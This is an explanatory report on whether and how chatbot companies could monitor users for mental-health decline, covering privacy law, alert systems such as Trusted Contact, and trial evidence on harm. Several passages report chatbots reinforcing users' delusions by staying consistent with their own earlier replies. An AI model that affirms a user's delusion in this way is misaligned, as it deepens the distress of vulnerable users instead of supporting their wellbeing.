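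This last argument supports less than it seems to, because counting problems across all users needs much less accuracy, and much less intrusion, than sending alerts about individuals. To learn how common a problem is, a company can analyse a random sample of conversations with the names removed, measure the detector's error rates on that sample, and correct the total for them, as in the calculation that turned 0.15% into 0.06%. Such a correction cannot show which flagged individuals are false positives.

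### The case against it

Monitoring everyone would create health information that users never chose to give. A man who asks for help with a cover letter may not expect the company to infer that he is probably depressed. When a condition is rare, most labels saying that a user has it would also be wrong, and a false label is hard to dispute if the user does not know it exists.

Defenders can reply that a company need not keep the labels for long or show them to staff. Short storage limits the damage, but slow decline takes months to measure, so a monitor for harmful drift cannot delete everything after a few days. It could keep a single score for every two weeks and delete the reasons behind it, although staff would then find it harder to check an alert.

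Monitoring may also stop people from being candid. Rottenberg may have confided in ChatGPT because it would not tell anyone. If 30% of the people at risk began to hide their thoughts, a detector with 90% sensitivity would find only 63% of everyone at risk. Those who hid their thoughts might also lose the relief of talking openly. Supporters of monitoring can answer that users have little reason to hide if the chatbot only replies more carefully, since no one else learns anything. That argument is weaker if the company alerts relatives.

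Monitoring also creates information that others could use for purposes besides safety. An insurer could use a depression score to set prices, an advertiser could use it to find people at a vulnerable moment, and the police or a court could demand it. A company can promise to use the scores only for safety, but later management can change the policy, and a promise to users does not override a court order. OpenAI already notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. None of these parties can obtain scores that a company never created or has already deleted.

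These objections are strongest against a permanent score attached to a named account, which is unfortunately also the feature that most resembles monitoring in therapy. They are much weaker against a chatbot that responds to signs of harm within the current conversation and stores nothing about them.

### European law on health data

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a person's physical or mental health as a special category of data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. An estimated PHQ-9 score linked to an account would almost certainly count as health data, even if the user had never mentioned depression.

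The exception most likely to fit a chatbot company is explicit consent for a specific purpose. Accepting general terms is not enough, and users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Clinics can rely on a separate exception for health care, but only if a professional with a duty of secrecy is responsible for the data. Another exception covers vital interests, such as saving a life, when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might justify sharing information in an emergency, but it is a poor basis for scoring millions of people who are able to consent.

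Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A more careful chatbot reply would probably not count as such a decision, but an automatic call to the police might. This is another reason to have a person carry out the second stage.

### Illinois's limits on AI in therapy

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and, under certain conditions, for tasks such as keeping records, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions by itself.

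The Act also forbids licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". An Illinois therapist who had a language model estimate a client's depression from session transcripts would probably break this rule. Adding up the client's answers to a PHQ-9 probably wouldn't break it, since that requires no AI.

The ban on detection applies to licensed professionals, so it does not directly stop the maker of a general-purpose chatbot from estimating users' moods. Oddly, a company that neither knows the user nor owes them confidentiality may be free to make an estimate that the user's own therapist is barred from using, as long as the company does not offer therapy.

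### California's duty to respond and report

California's rules push companies towards detection. *SB 300* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes companies' duties under the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025. To operate a companion chatbot, a company must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

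The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts some chatbots, such as customer service bots. According to the committee's analysis, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, though courts need not follow that reading.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243*, an analysis of the bill, the reports must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They may not contain personal information. An earlier draft would also have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts occurred and to undergo regular outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

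The counts in the final version will therefore measure how often companies show a helpline, but not how many users are at risk. Referrals could double because users are in more distress or because the company made its detector more sensitive. With the hypothetical detector, 88% of referrals would go to people who had shown no suicidal signs. The counts would be much easier to interpret if companies also reported their detectors' sensitivity and specificity, checked on a sample of conversations.

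The duty to refer applies once a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It does not require a company to track users' wellbeing over time, and it would not cover the man who feels wonderful because he believes he has discovered a new law of physics.

A second law, SB 1119, deals with minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it is called Adam's Law after the 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm and may be liable if they fail to act. The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can use chatbots.

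OpenAI already had alerts for parents who link their account to their child's, sent when software and human reviewers both detect possible acute distress. A month after Newsom signed the law, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that these safeguards had not worked as intended.

Liability for failing to act gives companies a reason to alert parents on weaker evidence. If teenagers showed suicidal signs at the same rate as ChatGPT users overall, the one-stage detector would send parents 9,985 false alerts and 1,350 correct ones each week for every million teenage users. The true rate among teenagers may well be higher, in which case a larger share of alerts would be correct, and a second stage would remove most of the false ones. But each additional check takes time and misses some of the teenagers the law is meant to protect.

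## Who can act on an alert when there is no clinician

The software that monitored Samira's anxiety did nothing about her rising score except report it to her therapist. The rest was the therapist's work, which had six parts:

- asking the patient what was happening
- interpreting the score in light of the answers
- changing the treatment
- arranging other care if the treatment was not enough
- following up to see whether the change had helped
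- being accountable for the result

A therapist cannot necessarily tell from a score how to adjust the treatment, as *Why do patients go off track?* points out, so some systems add clinical support tools. The tools described in *Working Towards the Development and Implementation of Precision Mental Healthcare* show the therapist the patient's most worrying answers, along with questions to think about and suggested interventions.

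Therapists still have to decide what to do. In interviews reviewed in *Psychotherapists’ Experience with In-Session Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring*, some said scores had helped them notice unhelpful processes, intensify a treatment or decide to end it. Others said they felt free to depart from their usual approach because of a patient's feedback. Therapists who are unsure can ask a supervisor, and *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* lists discussions with supervisors among the conditions that make feedback effective.

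Most chatbot users have nobody who does all six things. The possible substitutes are the chatbot, the user, a reviewer at the company, a friend and a clinician the user already sees.

### The chatbot itself

A chatbot is available at any hour and can respond to an alert in its next message. The most developed published example is OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, which carry notes about serious risk from one conversation to another. If a user writes about suicidal thoughts on Monday and on Wednesday asks a question that would seem harmless from anyone else, ChatGPT can use the note to recognise the danger, leave out harmful details and direct the user to help.

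OpenAI reports that safe responses across separate conversations improved by 52% for threats to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 16% for threats to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

These internal tests measured ChatGPT's replies but not what happened to users. The summaries cover only acute risks, so someone who slowly becomes more isolated or more convinced of a delusion would not prompt a note.

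Min and colleagues tested whether a chatbot with a long memory gives suitable support after a crisis. They turned the chat histories of 22 people into simulated users and varied their tone and health knowledge to make 1,584 versions. Each version had 60 sessions with an assistant that was based on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and had a memory similar to those of consumer chatbots. The simulations covered three conditions: no crisis, a crisis halfway through that the user never mentioned again, and a crisis that the user returned to one to three times. The crisis involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Running every version through each combination produced 14,256 simulations.

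With three mental health professionals, the researchers defined four stages of recovery, from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine. They divided the assistant's advice into immediate calming, connection to ongoing support and long-term care. They considered advice premature if it suited a later stage than the user had reached and the user hadn't asked for it, for example if the assistant recommended long-term habits to someone who was still overwhelmed.

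When the user never mentioned the crisis again, 21% of the advice was premature, compared with 15% when the user returned to it. In a narrower comparison, premature advice was about three times as common in messages after a crisis as in similar calm stretches of the same conversations (7.4% against 2.3%). Premature advice was most common with users whose recovery had stalled, at 18%, compared with 10% for those who were recovering steadily. In therapy, patients who have stopped improving are among those an alert helps most.

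The assistant seldom did anything the clinicians considered unproductive, such as dismissing the user's feelings. That happened in fewer than 2% of sessions. What it left out was a bigger problem:

| Type of crisis | Sessions missing expected support, user never returned to the crisis | Sessions missing expected support, user returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
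| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |

The most common omissions were following up and planning the next steps. A therapist can do both at the next appointment, but a chatbot session usually starts with whatever the user wants to discuss that day.

The study tested one assistant with simulated users and did not measure anyone's wellbeing. Language models did most of the scoring, though people checked samples. The assistant had no equivalent of OpenAI's safety summaries, so ChatGPT might do better.

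Min and colleagues do not conclude that chatbots should intervene more. A check-in might prevent a relapse, but it might also remind someone of a past crisis when they only wanted a recipe. A chatbot could ask users, once they are calmer, whether they want it to raise the subject again.

### When the monitor may be part of the problem

A chatbot may have contributed to the decline it is supposed to respond to. In the logs of people with delusional spirals, chatbots helped sustain delusional content by staying consistent with their own earlier messages. For example, if a chatbot had helped a lonely man come to believe he had discovered a new law of physics, it would have to assess that same belief when it received an alert.

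Giving the assessment to a separate model that took no part in the conversation would reduce this problem but would not remove the company's conflict of interest. For some users the best response is to spend much less time with the chatbot, and a company that earns money from use has a reason to prefer a different one.

Therapists have a milder version of the same conflict, because an alert may mean that their own treatment is failing. Clinics are partly protected against it because the patient fills in the questionnaire and a supervisor who did not provide the treatment can review the case. An outside auditor could do something similar for chatbots by reviewing a sample of alerts and the company's responses to them.

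Ending the conversation in response to an alert carries risk. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. Patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely or is ended for them tend to have worse outcomes, and patients tend to do better when they and their therapist repair a breakdown in the relationship. People who contact crisis lines often improve during the conversation, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement and the arrangements for further help.

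This evidence is indirect. Patients who leave therapy early may have been doing badly already, and Morrin writes that none of it proves any particular chatbot rule harmful. Continuing the conversation can also be harmful if every reply adds to a delusion. As a middle course, the chatbot could stop supporting the belief but stay in the conversation and help the user think of someone to talk to. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare ways of disengaging, which would test whether this approach works better than a refusal.

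### The user

A company could show users their own scores and let them decide what to do. This would be cheap and private, and users know things about their lives that don't appear in a transcript. However, the closest evidence, from online depression screening, is not encouraging.

Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, analysed a German trial called DISCOVER. Its participants had scored at least 10 on an online PHQ-9 but had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year. The trial randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

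- no result
- a standard message reporting significant depressive symptoms, with advice to see a professional and a link for making an appointment
- a version of the message tailored to their symptoms and beliefs about them

According to *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, another analysis of the trial, the feedback neither reduced depression nor led to sufficient care. German health insurance covers depression treatment, so cost probably does not explain the result.

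Sikorski and colleagues looked for harm among the 948 participants who followed the trial's procedures and supplied follow-up data. Feedback did not increase misdiagnosis or make depression scores more likely to worsen. After one month, however, 12.3% of those who received the standard message had worsened on the PHQ-9 question about death or self-harm, compared with 6.4% of those who received no feedback. The figure for the tailored message was 8.1%, not significantly higher than for no feedback. After six months, neither feedback group differed significantly from the group without feedback.

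The one-month difference could be due to chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes and counted a one-point change on one question. It is still a reason for caution, since the standard message is the kind a company could most easily send to millions of people.

DISCOVER gave people one result. A chart covering several months might be more useful, because someone could see that their mood had fallen since they started using a chatbot late at night, and change that habit. But a chart would reassure the man with the law of physics, because his depression score fell while he was getting worse. Even in therapy, where patients can discuss a confusing or discouraging score with someone, the evidence for showing them their scores is mixed.

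### A reviewer and a friend

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature divides the therapist's work between software, company staff and someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user chooses one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week for the feature to become active.
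3. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
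6. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice about difficult conversations. It includes none of the chat. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

The warning in step 4 is useful because it lets the user speak to the contact first. Human review should also prevent some false alerts. But the reviewers can't question the user as a therapist would. The contact can ask questions but doesn't know what the reviewers read, and so has little basis for doubting a reply of "I'm fine".

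The published steps end with the message to the contact, with no check on whether the contact saw it, got in touch or found the user safe. The contact may also be a poor choice by the time the alert arrives, for example if the user now believes the contact is plotting against them. The feature responds only to self-harm, so delusions, dependence and gradual withdrawal from other people would not trigger a message.

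Users may have trouble finding Trusted Contact even if they ask ChatGPT about it. When an NPR producer asked, ChatGPT first suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after a second prompt. In September 2026 the feature did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when someone types about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed. That could be too late, because the contact must first accept the invitation.

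Psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that a trained professional would help a patient work out whom to choose, which a chatbot cannot replicate. She still saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

### A clinician the user already sees

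Sophie Rottenberg already had a therapist when she confided in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. In the autumn of 2024 her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she was describing herself as depressed. According to NPR, she had been talking to ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. The exchange ran to nearly 1,800 pages. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her family found out about the conversations only months later.

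ChatGPT had recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing suicide risk who can get them into care. Rottenberg's therapist might have been able to do that but did not know about the danger. An agreed way of passing on a warning could have alerted the therapist, but Rottenberg might have refused it, or written less openly to ChatGPT if she knew her therapist could be warned.

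Therapists can also ask clients directly about chatbot use. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots this way. Of the 42 who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist. Half of the 42 had already finished therapy, so some may have started using chatbots only afterwards. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that widespread use combined with low disclosure is well documented, but that the effect of non-disclosure on treatment is unproven.

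The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* advises clinicians to raise the subject themselves and without judgement. For a more structured conversation, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, suggest five areas:

- how the patient uses AI
- why they use it
- how attached they are to it
- whether it affects their beliefs, decisions or safety
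- how it affects their daily life

These areas include much of what distress questionnaires leave out, such as dependence and growing certainty about a delusion. The framework could help a therapist interpret a score from another source, though Hudon and colleagues did not design it as a screening test and it produces no score itself. But many chatbot users have no therapist who could ask them about these areas.

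A mental health app could provide a clinician itself. The online treatment service in *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* has a fixed procedure for referring people to more intensive care if their symptoms get worse, as happened to 3.8% of participants in the evaluation. A chatbot app could use the same procedure if it collected questionnaire scores, had its users' contact details and had a service to refer them to. Without an agreement with such a service, the app may only be able to give users a phone number, and they may then have to join a waiting list.

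### What internet therapy shows about human help

Internet-delivered therapy is the nearest existing test of monitoring with little or no clinical contact. People work through reading and exercises at home, sometimes with written support from a therapist. Most programmes use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The content is fixed, so it cannot affirm a user's delusion as a chatbot's replies can.

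*Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) combined data on 3,805 adults with symptoms of depression from 13 randomised trials. No professional helped with the therapy, though four trials offered technical support. By the reliable change criterion, 5.8% of people in the programmes deteriorated, compared with 9.1% in control groups, such as people on a waiting list or receiving usual care. The odds ratio was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.83).

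So people can do better with a programme than without one even if no professional follows their progress. But the trials tested the treatment, not a response to alerts. Karyotaki and colleagues note that most self-guided programmes do not react when a participant gets worse. A general-purpose chatbot has no course of treatment to deliver, so a company cannot assume that it offers the same protection.

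Missing scores also leave some doubt about the programmes' advantage. About 28% of people in the programmes gave no final score, compared with 22% in the control groups, and the researchers estimated the missing results statistically. Among people in the programmes who gave a final score, 6.1% had deteriorated. If about 17% of those who left had deteriorated, and the control rate stayed at 9.1%, the advantage would disappear. No evidence shows that the rate among those who left was that high, but people who get worse may well be more likely to leave.

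Deterioration appears to be even rarer in routine internet therapy. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care* found an average rate of 2.9%, although fewer than half of the studies reported a rate.

Adding a prediction to a programme with some human support did not help much overall. *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 51 NHS practitioners supported 2,394 clients who were using SilverCloud online programmes. Clients typically received a written review of about 150 words every 10 to 14 days. The trial randomly assigned practitioners to give this usual support with or without access to a prediction of whether each client would reliably improve.

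Clients whose practitioners saw the predictions used the programme more than other clients did, but their symptoms improved no more on average. Among clients predicted not to improve, reliable improvement in depression was more common when the practitioner could see the prediction. That was a secondary result, and the researchers work for the company that makes SilverCloud. Practitioners decided for themselves how to respond to a poor prediction.

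A Swedish trial gave therapists a plan and extra time as well. Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2019), in *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures*, studied 251 people in a nine-week online programme for insomnia. In week 4, an algorithm classified 102 of them as likely to fail. The researchers randomly assigned half of this group to continue as before and half to an adapted treatment.

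The adapted treatment began with a phone interview of about 30 minutes, in which the therapist tried to identify what was hindering the treatment. The therapist and patient could then agree on phone support, printed materials or more reminders, but the therapist could not add therapeutic content. Adapting the treatment took about 14 extra minutes per patient per week, including the interview. Over the whole programme, therapists spent about three hours on each patient in adapted treatment and just under two on each of the others.

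The odds of treatment failure were about a third as high with the adapted treatment as with the standard one. Among patients with a final score, insomnia symptoms fell by at least half in 24 of the 49 who received the adapted treatment and 13 of the 50 who received the standard one. Because therapists knew that patients in both groups were at risk but could adapt the treatment in only one group, the benefit came from adapting the treatment and not from the warning alone.

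The trial provides little evidence about preventing deterioration, because too few patients in any group deteriorated to allow a comparison. It also excluded people with depression or other conditions needing urgent care, and it did not follow patients after treatment. The approach needs testing in other conditions, but a similar study of depressed adolescents, *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression*, failed to recruit enough participants.

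### What each kind of chatbot could offer

The table shows who could realistically do each part of the therapist's work.

| Task | Clinic-linked chatbot | Mental health app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Therapist or chatbot | Chatbot or staff | Chatbot |
| Interpreting | Therapist who knows the patient | Clinical staff, if the app has any | Software, with human review of acute risks |
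| Changing the treatment | Therapist | App or clinical staff | No treatment to change, only the chatbot's replies |
| Arranging other care | Therapist or clinic | Staff, through an agreed referral | User, prompted by the chatbot or a friend |
| Following up | Therapist at the next appointment | Staff or a scheduled questionnaire | Chatbot, if the user returns |
| Being accountable | Therapist and clinic | Company and any clinicians it employs | Company |

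The clinical model carries over fairly well to a chatbot linked to a clinic. The patient has a therapist, an intake score and a next appointment, and the chatbot can supply information from between sessions. The extra work also looks manageable. If 40% of a therapist's 50 patients were flagged and each flagged patient needed the 14 extra minutes from the insomnia trial, the total would be under five hours a week. Patients would have to agree on what the therapist can see, and the clinic would have to make clear that nobody is reading the chats at night.

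A mental health app could come close to this if it employed clinicians or had a firm agreement with a service that did. If it had 100,000 active users and flagged 10% of them, spending the same 14 minutes on each flagged user would take about 58 full-time staff. An app without such staff could still offer a tested self-guided programme, and the trials suggest that fewer people would get worse with one than with no treatment. It should not present its alerts as clinical supervision, because no clinician would receive them.

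General-purpose chatbots have the weakest substitute for a clinician. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were flagged, giving each of them 14 minutes of human help a week would take about 52,500 full-time staff. Companies are therefore likely to rely on more careful replies for most users and to involve another person only in acute cases. Safety summaries and Trusted Contact both fit that pattern, and neither would respond to someone who gets steadily worse without mentioning self-harm or violence.

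## Whether the chatbot caused the decline

A company can use the same scores to find users who are getting worse, so that someone can respond, or to judge whether its chatbot harms users. Like a therapist, it can respond to a user without knowing the cause of the decline. But harmful drift is by definition a decline to which the conversations contribute, and a worsening score is evidence only of the decline, so judging the chatbot also requires evidence about the cause.

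### Why one person's history seldom settles the cause

People who get worse while using a chatbot have usually had other things happen to them as well. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is a case report about a patient with drug-induced psychosis. The clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and deterioration, not as the primary cause.

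When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they can check whether the symptom fades after the patient stops taking the drug and returns if the patient starts again. This is harder with a chatbot. Someone who stops using one when admitted to hospital may also start medication, sleep properly and spend time with other people, any of which could explain a recovery.

Comparing heavy users with light users has a different problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, found that problematic use is associated with mental health symptoms. But people may turn to a chatbot because they already feel bad, and heavy use can itself be a symptom. Someone with mania needs little sleep and may talk to a chatbot through the night, while someone with depression may stop answering friends and write to a chatbot instead. The chatbot could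 also be making these people worse, and all three explanations may be true at once.

*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far suggests how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

### How regression to the mean can hide harm

People whose first score is unusually high tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing has helped them. Some were having a bad week when they first answered, and others happened to overstate their symptoms. This is regression to the mean. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected later score is:

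later score = population average + correlation × (first score − population average)

The correlation here is between the same people's scores on the two occasions. Suppose the population averages 6 on the PHQ-9, an app's new users average 16, and the correlation is 0.7. Their expected later average is 6 + 0.7 × (16 − 6), or 13. The company sees a 3-point improvement even though the app had no effect.

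Now suppose the app makes every user 2 points worse than they would otherwise have been. The later average is 15, so users still appear to have improved by a point. The table also shows the share of users whose scores rise by at least 6 points, the threshold NHS Talking Therapies uses, assuming scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6.

| Users | Average later score | Share who deteriorate |
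|---|---|---|
| Start at 16, app has no effect | 13 | 1.8% |
| Start at 16, app adds 2 points | 15 | 5.1% |
| Start at 6, app has no effect | 6 | 8.1% |

The harmful app nearly triples the deterioration rate among users who start at 16, but their rate is still lower than that of average people whom the app does not affect. A company that compared its distressed users with the general public could conclude that the app protects them.

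A starting average of 16 is realistic because Ash users in the study of text-derived scores had the same average. Regression to the mean could also explain the 1.3-point fall in depression scores in Spring Health's two-week pilot, which recruited people with symptoms and had no comparison group. Regression matters less for a general-purpose chatbot whose new users start near the population average, unless the company looks only at users it has flagged.

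A comparison group deals with this problem because its scores regress too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, probably because people were making friends, but it fell faster in the group with the app. Only the difference between the groups counts as an effect of the app.

### How therapy research compares therapists

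Researchers who compare therapists' results face a similar problem, because therapists treat different kinds of patients. The usual solution is to adjust for case mix, meaning the characteristics patients have at the start of therapy that affect their chances of improving. These include the intake score, the diagnosis, how long the problem has lasted, and whether the patient has a job.

In a simple version, researchers use records from many therapists to estimate each patient's risk of deterioration. For example, the risk might be 5% for patients with a single recent problem and 12% for those with several long-standing ones. The researchers add up these risks for one therapist's patients and compare the total with the number who deteriorated.

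| | Therapist A | Therapist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with one recent problem | 160 | 40 |
| Patients with several long-standing problems | 40 | 160 |
| Expected to deteriorate | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Actually deteriorated | 16 (8%) | 20 (10%) |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Therapist B has the higher deterioration rate but does slightly better than expected given a harder caseload. Therapist A does worse than expected, but only by about three patients out of 200, which could easily be chance. Researchers therefore often use multilevel models, which pull the estimates for therapists with few patients towards the average. Researchers can compare whole services in the same way.

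The adjustment works only for recorded characteristics. If Therapist A's patients are poorer and nobody has recorded their income, the therapist gets the blame for the effects of poverty. Even a sound comparison cannot show which of the 16 patients would have done better with someone else.

### Comparing versions of a chatbot

A version of a chatbot can take the place of the therapist in this comparison. It has far more users than any therapist has patients, so chance is less of a problem. Case mix is harder to handle, because companies rarely have a user's intake score or history. Users also choose their versions to some extent. If paying subscribers get a new model first, its users may differ from everyone else in income, age and hours of use.

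Comparing the same users before and after an update avoids some of these differences, but other things change over the same weeks. A staggered release helps separate the update's effect from those changes. Suppose half of users get a new version in March and the rest in May. Between winter and April, the deterioration rate rises from 5.0% to 6.1% in the early group and from 5.0% to 5.4% in the group still waiting. Exams, the news or the season may explain the 0.4-point rise that both groups share. The remaining 0.7 points are the estimated effect of the new version.

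That estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the early group is one country and the late group another. Choosing at random who goes first makes the assumption much safer. It also makes the groups alike, on average, in characteristics nobody has measured.

The company would have to count every user under the version it assigned to them, even if they later switched or left. Otherwise a version that drove unhappy users away would look better than it is. The company should also compare versions using questionnaires, since an update can shift text-derived scores even if users' condition hasn't changed.

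Comparing versions cannot show whether people would be better off without either. To find that out, a company could pay a random group of users to stop using the chatbot for a month, as researchers have done with Facebook.

### How many users a comparison needs

Deterioration is uncommon, so a small increase is hard to detect. The standard formula for two equal groups is:

users per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

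Here p₁ and p₂ are the deterioration rates with the old and new versions. The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% requires about 8,150 users in each group. If only half of users answer the follow-up questionnaire, the company has to invite about 16,300 per group. Even then, the results may be misleading if users who get worse are less likely to reply.

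| Outcome | Old version | New version | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| Deterioration | 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| Deterioration | 5% | 5.1% | 750,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% | 0.084% | 616,000 |

The last row starts from OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT users and, like the second row, assumes the new version raises the rate by a fifth. Outside researchers could hardly recruit that many people, but a company with 900 million weekly users could.

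Even a clear result would not identify who was harmed. If 10,000 people used the new version and 600 deteriorated, about 500 of them would have deteriorated with the old version too. The new version would account for roughly one in six of these cases, but no one could tell from the data which ones.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

In the best-known trial of chatbot use over time, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot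 and problematic use, but not depression.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage disappeared at high levels of use.

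People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after adjustment for their starting levels. This is the trial's most relevant result for harmful drift, but participants chose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and led them to use ChatGPT more. The trial randomised only voice and topic, so only its findings about those are experimental evidence of cause.

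People who were very lonely at the start tended to be less lonely at the end, and very sociable people became less sociable. Fang and colleagues say this may be due to regression to the mean or to the limits of the scales.

### Later trials

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run or helped with several larger trials. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, wellbeing was slightly lower in the group that had discussed problems than in the control group. Two to three weeks later the groups did not differ, although about three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's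 advice.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm to individuals that might not show up in the average. They counted people whose score rose by at least 2 points on two-question versions of the depression and anxiety forms, and people who crossed the cut-off for probable illness. About 6 to 8% did so in every group, with no sign of a difference between groups.

This is a useful estimate of how many people appear to get worse within a few weeks anyway, though such short forms are noisy and some of those people may not have changed. The trial is weak evidence that advice harms nobody. If the nine groups were equal in size, the control group had about 256 people, and the trial could reliably have detected a rise from 7% only if the rate reached about 12%. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so a harm common to all chatbot conversations would not have shown up in the comparison.

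*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison of versions described above. The researchers made five variants of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adjusting its internal activations to change how strongly it behaved like someone seeking a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one variant and to either emotional or political topics. Participants then had short conversations with their variant every weekday for four weeks.

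Relationship-seeking chatbots made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation. After a month, the people who had discussed emotions were no worse off than this comparison group, and those who had discussed politics were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than directly caused harm, but they did not assign people at random between the two studies.

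They also classified how each person changed over the month. For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew while their liking for the chatbot fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. The relationship-seeking variants produced one more such case for every 23 people than the relationship-avoiding ones, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. This pattern is not a diagnosis, and the researchers tested only for an increase. But counting the people in each randomised group who follow a given pattern can reveal an effect on some people that the average does not show.

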